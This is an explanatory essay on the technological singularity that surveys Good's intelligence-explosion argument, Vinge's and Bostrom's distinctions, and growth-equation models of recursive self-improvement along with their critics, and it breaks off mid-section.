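# The Technological Singularity: Growth in the Amount and in the Kind of Intelligence, and Why Changes of Kind Are Hard to Forecast

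## What people have meant by the singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes change so fast, or so strange, that earlier models of the future fail. In most versions, people build a machine that is better than they are at building machines, and progress then continues without them. The idea dates from the middle of the twentieth century. It spread in the 1990s through the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and in the 2000s through the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued about it since.

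The "or" in that definition joins two different kinds of change. Very fast change could just bring more of what people already know sooner, while strange change would bring something they have never experienced. People who use the word often argue for one and conclude the other. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, describes the term as inconsistent and says that AI alignment researchers no longer use it much. Heads of AI companies do use it. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and in the same remarks placed the moment on "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point. His claim is about speed, which is not what Vinge meant by the word.

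### Von Neumann's remark

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Von Neumann, a fellow mathematician and friend who helped found game theory and modern computing, had died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

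This sentence doesn't mention superhuman machines. It is Ulam's paraphrase, and it is about technology and ways of life. Just before it, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science and turn to entirely different things, so the break they discussed may have had as much to do with values as with machinery. "Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term for a point near which a function comes as close as you like to every possible value. Both men knew the term, but Ulam doesn't suggest that they meant it so exactly. He also writes that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were amazingly correct, but that the calamity he expected almost immediately after it never came.

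The idea of thinking machines arose separately. In 1951, Alan Turing thought that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas; Muehlhauser, 2012). The British statistician I. J. Good turned this idea into an argument with a definite mechanism.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only two sentences for it. Taken apart, they run like this:

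1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

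The inference to better machines looks sound. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it was a better designer than they are, it could presumably improve on their best work, which includes itself. The inference to an explosion needs a further premise, but Good asserts that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow without supplying one. Suppose successive machines score 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on along some scale of intelligence, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but none reaches 2. An explosion requires that the gains not shrink too quickly, and Good's premises only rank the machines, without specifying how much better each one is than the last.

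Good's writings suggest more than one meaning of "better". In Good (1962), an earlier version of the argument, a better machine is a cheaper and larger one. The paper starts from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Good supposed that people could probably match a baby at many times the expense, and reach the level of "the baby Newton" for a small percentage more. They could then educate this machine and ask it to design one that was "far more economical and larger".

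In a similar passage of the 1965 paper, Good responds to B. V. Bowden, who had told British television viewers that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with merely human intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that at double the cost it could show ultraintelligence. He gave no calculation for the doubling, and the argument treats intelligence as a quantity that more money can buy. Yet in the introduction Good declines to guess what principles the later machines will follow, and in the conclusions he expects them to transform society "in an unimaginable way", which is an odd expectation for a machine that is only cheaper and bigger. He seems to have had in mind both more intelligence and a different kind of intelligence, and he didn't have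 to choose between them because the word "better" covers both.

### Three schools under one word

Vinge adopted Good's machine but emphasized how little people can foresee afterwards, rather than how fast the machine improves. His 1993 essay, which circulates online as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, describes the singularity as the point where people must discard their old models. He later explained the word in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005). In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, and nothing has to become infinite there. The fact that nothing in the physical world grows without limit is therefore not an objection to Vinge's idea.

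By 2007 the word had several meanings, which annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, starts from the observation that technological advances speed up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong form of this view, technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so we can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

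Yudkowsky named the event-horizon school after the boundary of a black hole and listed Vinge as its advocate. The school holds that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from most science fiction. The strong form adds that nobody can predict such a future. You have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it will move, and by the same reasoning only a superhuman mind could know what a superhuman mind will do.

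Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence-explosion school. Intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky points out that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone forecasts the technology of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. A strong believer in the event horizon must reject the forecast because that world would be controlled by minds nobody can predict. A strong believer in the explosion must also reject it, because the past trend came from engineers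 who think at the speed of neurons, and progress should be faster once the engineers run at the speed of transistors. The strong event horizon and explosion claims are also hard to reconcile with each other, although Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out, because anyone who says that the machines will keep improving themselves until they reach physical limits has already predicted much of what they will do.

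The chain-reaction version fixes the gap in Good's argument. If every improvement leads to more than one other of similar magnitude, the gains cannot dwindle as they did in the series of machines that never reached 2. But calling improvements similar in magnitude requires a unit for comparing them, and it is not obvious that intelligence has one.

The word has more uses than Yudkowsky's three schools cover. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine. One is infinite progress in a finite time, which few if any people find plausible. Another is the moment when progress stops speeding up and starts to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean. Yudkowsky had already dismissed this last use as only a definition, and his reason, that it had no premises and no consequences, seems a fair test of any use of the word.

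### Three claims that can come apart

The economist Robin Hanson had tried to define the idea precisely nine years before Yudkowsky. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) lists more than thirty people he invited to comment on Vinge's version, including Good. A two-week open debate followed on a mailing list in September.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sent probably the most useful reply, which *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted with the other comments. Bostrom thought that "the singularity" could refer to at least three distinct claims: verticality, that technological development at some point becomes extremely fast; superintelligence, that someone creates superhuman AI; and unpredictability, that there is a point beyond which nobody can foresee anything, except perhaps what follows directly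 from physics.

Any of these could be true while the other two are false. For example, Verticality could be true alone if it became possible to copy human minds onto computers. A billion copied engineers might advance technology very quickly even if none were cleverer than the person they were copied from, and an economist might still be able to forecast a good deal about the result. Sandberg's survey of growth models makes the speed at least believable, since extremely rapid growth becomes likely in those models once minds can be copied.

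The philosopher Max More, another of the commentators, expected roughly Superintelligence without Verticality. He had no doubt that AI would reach the human level and in time pass it. But he thought a superintelligence would still have to wait for experiments to finish, raise money and get slower people and organisations to cooperate, so he predicted a "surge" rather than the singularity Vinge predicted. Unpredictability may need no new technology at all. Alexander Chislenko, who also commented, suggested that the point of unpredictability had already arrived for most people, because civilisation had become a tangle of people and machines that nobody had an adequate model of.

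Three claims that can each be true or false make eight possible futures, and people have used the word "singularity" for several of them. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two claims came true and Unpredictability failed, we should say that there was no singularity or that there was one whose nature Vinge had got wrong. He called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not talk past each other. He took the possibility seriously because he doubted Unpredictability even if the other two claims were granted. In the same year, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) made the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

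Vinge replied by reducing his idea to two points, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if progress went on for some years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. So he kept Superintelligence and a milder version of Unpredictability. Neither point includes Speed, and elsewhere in the exchange he expected only the "appearance" of Verticality. Hanson then gave up, complaining in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) that Vinge seems to mean no more than that big changes will come when there are superhumans. This is a little hard on Vinge, because "qualitatively" means that the progress will be different in kind and not merely greater. That difference in kind still has to be explained.

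### More of the same, and something new

Quantitative growth is an increase in something countable, such as speed, copies, memory, computing power or test score. A woman who goes from reading 200 words a minute to 400 has more of an ability she already had. Qualitative change is the gain of an ability that no practical amount of one's earlier abilities would have provided, as when a man learns to read. Before he learned, he could not have read a letter even if he had stared at it all week or called in a hundred neighbours who could not read either.

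The word "practical" matters here because, given several centuries and a large enough library, the neighbours might work out the script for themselves. Someone could then argue that reading differs from staring only in amount. Much of the disagreement about higher intelligence is of this sort. Vinge called a mind that is like a human one but faster "weak superhumanity", and he thought that a stronger form was possible. Others suspect that the stronger form is the weak one with more time.

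The other terms are ambiguous in the same way. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Wilks (2019), in a lecture critical of Bostrom, points out that Bostrom concedes this preliminary definition is vague. It is also slightly weaker than Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass humans at *all* intellectual activities. The difference matters because a machine that beat everyone at everything except designing machines would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition but would not set off Good's explosion. Conversely, a machine that beat everyone only at designing machines might set one off without being a superintelligence.

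Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. It does not have to lead to an intelligence explosion. If each round of improvement is harder than the last, progress may stay level or dwindle even as machines do more of the work, as in the line of machines that never reached 2. So evidence that AI is helping to build AI is not yet evidence that an intelligence explosion is about to happen.

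To tell whether growth in machine intelligence has become runaway growth, people need a way to measure it. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, to compare AI systems. But the same rise in score, say from 40 to 80 percent, can mean either that a system has become more reliable at something it could already partly do or that it has learned to do something it could not do before.

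People who write about the singularity hold roughly four views of what a higher intelligence would be. Some think that intelligence grows in amount, so one can chart it and extend the chart. Others think that certain gains are changes of kind. A third group thinks that humans have already crossed the last threshold that matters, and that anything smarter will be faster or better equipped but still within human understanding. A fourth thinks that "higher intelligence" is a loose name for many abilities that need not rise together. The four groups disagree about whether test scores measure intelligence or only rank it, whether a smooth curve gives any sign that a new ability is coming, what the record of past forecasts shows, and whether a greater mind is unpredictable in principle or just hard to predict.

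## The view that intelligence grows by amount and can be charted

Someone who thinks that intelligence grows in amount can write Good's argument as an equation. Let A stand for the ability of AI systems on some scale, and suppose that better systems do more of the work of building their successors. The speed at which A rises then depends on A itself. Economists usually write this as

dA/dt = kA^r

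Here dA/dt is how much A rises per year, k is a constant that sets the pace, and the exponent r expresses the returns. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, and if r is 2, doubling A quadruples it. Good's argument leaves out the size of each gain. The main attraction of treating the intelligence explosion as a growth curve is that r expresses this as a number people can try to measure.

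### What the exponent does

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes how A grows for different values of r. When r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. When r is between 0 and 1, A rises by more each year but by a shrinking percentage. At r = ½, it grows with the square of time. When r is 1, the percentage stays constant, which is exponential growth. When r is above 1, the percentage keeps rising and the curve approaches a vertical asymptote, a date before which A passes every finite level. Ord calls this singular growth.

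The date is easy to find. Getting from A to slightly more than A takes a time equal to the small gain divided by the speed, kA^r. If A starts at 1 and r is above 1, these times add up, all the way to infinity, to

t* = 1 / (k(r − 1))

If r is 1 or less, the sum has no limit, so there is no such date. With k = 1 per year and r = 1.2, the asymptote is at 5 years, and the curve is A = (5/(5 − t))^5. The table compares this curve with two slower ones that have the same start and the same k.

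| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 9 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 4.9 | 12 | 134 | 312,500,000 |

The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved the same equation with the exponent written as (n + 1)/n, which puts the asymptote at t = n. The last column of the table shows his case n = 5. He had not expected modest exponents to produce an asymptote, and was surprised that even an exponent of 2 did. An exponent of 1.01 only delays the asymptote to year 100.

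A model in which a quantity goes to infinity can still be useful, though hardly anyone thinks a real quantity would do so. Sandberg points out that the equations of gravity also contain infinities, which only mark where the theory stops applying. Ord adds that a hyperbola might fit for only a short time and still cover a very large range of abilities. As the table shows, a model that broke down five weeks before the asymptote would already have been accurate through a 300-million-fold rise.

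A less familiar weakness of the equation is that A never levels off, whatever the value of r. Even when r is far below zero, A rises slowly without limit, so the equation cannot reproduce the line of machines that improve forever but never reach 2. Anyone who uses the equation assumes that there is no ceiling unless they add one separately.

### Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, published a model of this kind in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). In the model, money buys computers that work as extra computer scientists, and the price of computing falls faster the more computer scientists there are. The price halves every four years with only the human community at work, and every two years with twice as many minds. The model starts when ten thousand machines, each with about the computing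 power of a brain, together cost 100 million dollars. If a year's spending at that starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community, the model reaches its asymptote after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half.

Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the time to reach the asymptote less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback loop once it is running. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and expected a scientific community perhaps 100 times as large within the 11 years. He asked his readers to imagine relativity, cars, rockets, nuclear bombs, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

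*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) describes a similar loop, in which each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. When humans do all the thinking, knowledge grows steadily, so computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the thinking instead, their speed follows −1/t, which rises without limit as t approaches 0 from below. Moravec thought it most realistic that humans keep working at their old pace while computers gradually overtake them.

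In that mixed case, growth stays close to a plain exponential for a long time. If Moore's law means a doubling every two years, Moravec's curve is less than one percent above plain exponential growth 14 years before the asymptote, and only about 55 percent above it three years before. Someone with noisy data could easily miss the difference.

Moravec called his own assumption about knowledge "surely too optimistic", since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of multiplying them. He weakened it in several ways and found that the asymptote usually remained.

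Kurzweil's version, the law of accelerating returns, is less specific to AI. As Sandberg summarises it, the methods of each stage of evolution, biological or technological, produce the next stage. A given technique, such as shrinking transistors, brings exponential growth until engineers exhaust it, and then another technique replaces it. Success also attracts resources, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Sandberg finds it hard to justify Kurzweil's assumption that computing resources grow along a fixed exponential, unaffected by the growth of knowledge. Sandberg points out that the model would have an asymptote if there were any feedback from knowledge to resources.

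Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the technological singularity, preferred an equation without a mathematical singularity. Ord reports that Kurzweil could not see how to get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec, he proposed that speed should rise as A log A. In his example of a network, doubling the number of users doubles the number of people served, but the network's value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of its size. Moravec had tried nearly the same equation. It produces super-exponential growth, an exponential of an exponential, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. If the logarithm is squared, growth does reach infinity at a finite date.

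Sandberg's survey suggests that we can't tell from history which of these curves is right. The economist Michael Kremer found that over most of human history the population's growth rate rose with the population, as one would expect if more people have more ideas and more ideas feed more people. This pattern, which is growth with r = 2, has not fitted the data since about 1970. Hanson found that a few successive exponentials fit world output over two million years better than a hyperbola does. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era, and another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to a few weeks. Theodore Modis collected a list of evolutionary turning points and concluded that the growth of complexity was about halfway through a single S-curve, but Kurzweil replotted the same list and saw the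 pace of major changes doubling every decade. Another author used five data points to derive a formula for "mindsteps" that converges on 2053.

### A research industry in which software does the research

The recent models start from how research works rather than from long-run history. Ord traces them to the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 proposed the equation

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ allows for people who duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. If λ is ½, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β allows for ideas that become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. In Jones's account, technology has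 grown exponentially only because the number of researchers kept growing.

Now let software take the researchers' place. Let A measure its efficiency, so that doubling A allows twice as many AI researchers to run on the same computers. If C is the amount of computing power, the workforce is L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays roughly constant, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular when λ is larger than β, meaning the extra researchers that come with each improvement more than make up for the extra difficulty of the next one. If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 0.5 with a fixed human staff, and the growth rate gradually falls. With software as the staff, the exponent is 1.3. Ideas are equally hard to find in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the supply of researchers.

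Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply this reasoning to the present. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They concentrate on software because a company can use a better program almost at once, while new chips depend on factories that take years to build. According to Anthropic figures they cite, the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

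Chan and colleagues also estimate how large an automated workforce would be. OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) each day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives a workforce of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow that this could be ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's. At the current pace of efficiency gains, the workforce would then grow a hundredfold in months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much.

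### How large the returns are

Several frictions could stop the loop, though Chan and colleagues found only limited evidence for most of them. The evidence is strongest for diminishing returns. Computing power for experiments might run short, and an explosion looks impossible if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they do. Data might also run short, although models now learn from their own attempts in coding and mathematics. Some tasks may resist automation. Some processes also take time, especially training runs, which can last three months or more.

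For diminishing returns, they rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three subfields of AI with the number of people publishing in them. The central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. The 90 percent intervals are wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

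Chan and colleagues define this r as λ/β, which is roughly the number of times software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles and stays on that path. It is different from the exponent in the growth equation. Both exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but their values can differ a good deal. For example, r is 1.5 both when λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2 and when λ = 3 and β = 2, but the exponent is 1.1 in the first case and 2 in the second. An r of 1.5 therefore implies that progress would accelerate, but not how sharply.

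The difference happens to vanish in the published averages. Across the three subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so the ratio and the exponent are both about 1.39. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI took over all the research, each doubling of A would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, as recent doublings of training efficiency have, progress would be ten times as fast as now after about 17 months. But the infinite series of doublings would take only about 19 months in total, and the equation may not hold so close to the asymptote.

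The average λ of 1.40 is also peculiar, because Ord describes λ as at most 1, since researchers get in each other's way. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6. That may be true of machines. Solomonoff thought so because the parts of one large machine can share their thoughts in full detail, and the motto above his afterthoughts is that two experts in one head are better than two in one room. However, the estimates come from human authors, who share thoughts by writing papers. If λ were 1 and β were unchanged, the exponent would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion, though a fit with that restriction would presumably change β as well.

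Computing power may explain part of the oddity. It grew rapidly in the same years as the research community, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to bigger computers, which would make the true r lower. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, and counting researchers ignores any improvement in their quality. Including these would make r higher. Economists have also tested these equations only on growth of a few percent a year. The central estimates are a reason to take an explosion seriously, but the intervals are too wide to support a much stronger conclusion.

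### The time it takes to go round the loop

All of these equations treat improvement as continuous, as though software became slightly better at every instant and used the gain immediately. Real feedback loops proceed in steps. Ord compares them to a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. In AI research a step may last months. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time, and it matters more for the asymptote than the size of each gain.

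If each loop takes at least a fixed time, only finitely many loops can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date, however large the gains are. An asymptote requires the loops to shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord proves that this condition, together with gains that add up without limit, is necessary and sufficient.

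He illustrates it with a simplified version of Solomonoff's model. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years the speed would be infinite. But for that to happen, the eleventh doubling would have to take 17 hours and the twenty-first one minute, including the time to design, manufacture and install the chips. If no doubling could take less than a month, the speed would stay finite, but by the end of the fifth year computers would still be more than 250,000 times as fast as at the start.

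Whether growth has an asymptote is a poor guide to how drastic it would be. In one of Ord's examples, the loops take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A. The total time grows without limit, so there is no asymptote. Yet if A starts at 1, it goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in a little over two years. In another example, the loops shorten slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, while the gains in A shrink as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. There is an asymptote after about a century, but the first million loops raise A by only about 14.

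Once the loop takes time, growth that is super-exponential but not singular stops being the curiosity that Kurzweil's A log A seemed to be. Ord regards it as the default. He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink towards zero. Replacing the machines that print the finest chips takes decades and improving a model's main training takes months. Rewriting the software around a finished model can take seconds, but those gains would probably run out quickly if the model itself stayed the same. He sketches what an explosion might look like if each loop raised A by a constant percentage:

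1. Human researchers drive exponential growth, as they do now.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the loops get shorter, so the growth rate climbs and growth is super-exponential.
3. The loops reach their minimum length, and growth settles into a new, much faster exponential.
4. A approaches some ceiling and levels off.

The limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available data might stop growth before intelligence reaches the highest level that physics allows.

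This makes the beginning of an explosion hard to interpret. Suppose that AI capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent in the third. That growth would be super-exponential, but if the rate kept rising by ten points a month, capability would never reach an asymptote, as it would with super-exponential growth under the power-law equation. Ord shows more generally that past returns, however well measured, cannot prove or rule out singular growth, which depends on the whole curve.

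### Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and the sceptics

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not justified their growth assumptions. They claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, which requires rapid growth to last through many rounds of improvement. Thorstad thinks this claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Rapid growth does not always last. A famous 1960 model projected that the world's population would reach infinity in 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

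Much of Thorstad's case is that ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law continued only because companies kept adding people and money. Thorstad expects the same when machines do the research, because the nature of the problem makes easy discoveries run out, whoever works on it.

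Thorstad is surely right that ideas get harder to find, but Jones's equation already includes this effect, as β. The outcome depends on how strong the effect is compared with the growth of the workforce, and Thorstad's chip example counts against his conclusion. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with roughly five doublings of transistors, even as research productivity fell sharply. If better chips had added chip researchers as readily as more efficient software might add AI researchers, these returns would have been far more than enough to sustain the feedback loop. The measure of effort includes spending on equipment as well as people, so this estimate overstates what researchers alone would achieve, and software may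 not behave like chips. Still, the growing difficulty of finding ideas does not by itself rule out the loop.

Thorstad has a stronger reply to arguments from brief periods of success. The philosopher David Chalmers defended the intelligence explosion partly by comparing Turing with an average person. He argued that a small difference in their ability to design machines led to a very large difference in the machines. Thorstad objects that this comparison covers only one early moment, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Ord's mathematics supports this objection, but it equally undermines a sceptic's extrapolation from a few years of disappointing returns.

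A bottleneck would also limit the loop. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the rest cannot speed up at all, the whole can become at most ten times faster. That limit would rule out most of what he is arguing against, but it would not make the result harmless. Even a steady tenfold speed-up, as Ord says, would fit a decade of progress into every year.

Some people expect the slow tenth to be the work that humans do. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that many companies now let AI write nearly all of their code, yet they ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, while humans keep the essential but hard-to-describe work between those tasks. If this division of work lasts, full automation of tasks will not mean full automation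 of research, and the step from L to CA in the equation fails. Whether it will last is uncertain, and Narayanan allows that AI agents may soon overcome their weaknesses in creativity and judgment.

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, disputes the estimates. He calculates that, on the best current data, the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away. If a self-sustaining loop has a strength of 1, today's would be between 0.1 and 0.2, well below the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. Part of the gap may come from how credit for past progress is divided between researchers and growing computing power, which is also where the higher estimates are weakest. Naam writes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be the next to do so.

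Chan and colleagues agree that automation has not yet brought gains large enough to set off an explosion, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, even though he has long argued that models are less productive than they look because they learn poorly on the job. Noah Smith (2026), who published Naam's essay on his blog, now questions in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* whether discussions of AI safety should centre on an explosion at all. The arithmetic partly supports him, since a great deal can happen well below the threshold.

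Thorstad's remaining objection is about what A measures. Over fifty years the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, weather forecasting and several other fields, exponential increases in computing power have produced roughly linear gains in performance. Those comparisons depend on how one scores performance. But if intelligence does rise much more slowly than the resources put into it, a steep curve for efficiency could accompany a much gentler one for intelligence.

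### More workers, or better ones

Ord concedes that when A stands for efficiency, "this isn't really a model of an *intelligence explosion* at all". It describes an explosion of efficiency, or more precisely of labour, in which there are more and more AI researchers, each about as good as a human one. Economists sensibly choose this measure because they can count how many copies of a program run on a computer, while nobody agrees on how to quantify intelligence. Ord regards the result as something like a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that was more effective. He describes modelling an actual intelligence explosion as a remaining gap.

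The gap also affects the estimates of r. The derivation of the exponent is straightforward when A is the efficiency of running AI systems, because doubling that efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers. The existing estimates, however, use the efficiency of training, and more efficient training leads to more capable researchers rather than more of them. To connect the two, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain in capability, which they call potentially questionable. They add that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius, although in the equations a large enough number always can.

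## The view that some gains in intelligence are changes of kind

People who believe in changes of kind think that no number of lesser minds could solve some problems, however fast those minds ran.

### A fast dog

Speeding up a human-like mind gives only weak superhumanity. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, finds it hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, so he imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He clearly expects the answer to be no, though he allows that it might be different if someone had first cleverly rewired the dog's mind.

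Speed only multiplies what a mind already does. If a dog makes no progress towards long division in an afternoon, it will make none in a million afternoons. But it is hard to tell no progress from very slow progress. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for more than nine-tenths of that time people had no farms and no writing. Someone who watched the first 200,000 years could reasonably have concluded that people would never arrive at calculus, however long they lived. The difference between people and dogs is presumably that people build on what earlier people learned and dogs hardly do. That may well be a difference in kind, but the evidence for it has to come from studying dogs and people, because the thought experiment assumes it.

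Vinge also makes a comparison between people and animals that fits awkwardly with his example of the sped-up dog. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to try out each possibility in the world. People can try out possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines will run these trials faster still, and Vinge expects the result to differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals. This is an argument from speed, but he used the dog to argue that speed is not enough. Perhaps the change of kind was the ability to run trials mentally at all, and the speed followed from it. If so, a machine that only runs the trials faster is weakly superhuman.

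Vinge's case for the strong form relies on other features. Such minds could communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit a problem. Living this way would be very strange, but it is less clear that it would allow any thought that a large, fast group of ordinary minds could not eventually have.

### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides superintelligence into three categories, where Vinge had two. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it could do about four thousand years of one person's work in a single working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that together they far outperform any mind or group that exists today. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human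 mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

In *Superintelligence 5*, notes for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) compares these forms to three ways of being a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. She doubts that the collective form adds much. Ten people looking for the same fact online will find it only a little sooner than one person, but one person working ten times as fast will find it in a tenth of the time. A group may have a useful variety of approaches, but a single fast mind could try them one after another.

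Bostrom argues for the quality form by pointing to faculties that some minds lack. Other animals have no complex language, plan little for the distant future and do little abstract reasoning. Slowness and small numbers don't seem to explain this, since some animals have bigger brains than humans and ants cooperate in enormous colonies. Some people also lack faculties that others have. Someone with congenital amusia can have normal hearing and ordinary intelligence but fail to recognise a familiar tune, even when it is played slowly. By analogy, there may be faculties that no human has, and people would not notice that they lacked them.

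The argument shows little more than that such faculties are conceivable. Any list of what dogs lack consists of things people have, so we cannot use it to determine whether there are faculties that people lack too. A person with amusia can learn from friends that they are missing something, but humanity as a whole has no one to learn this from.

### Whether reach undoes the distinction

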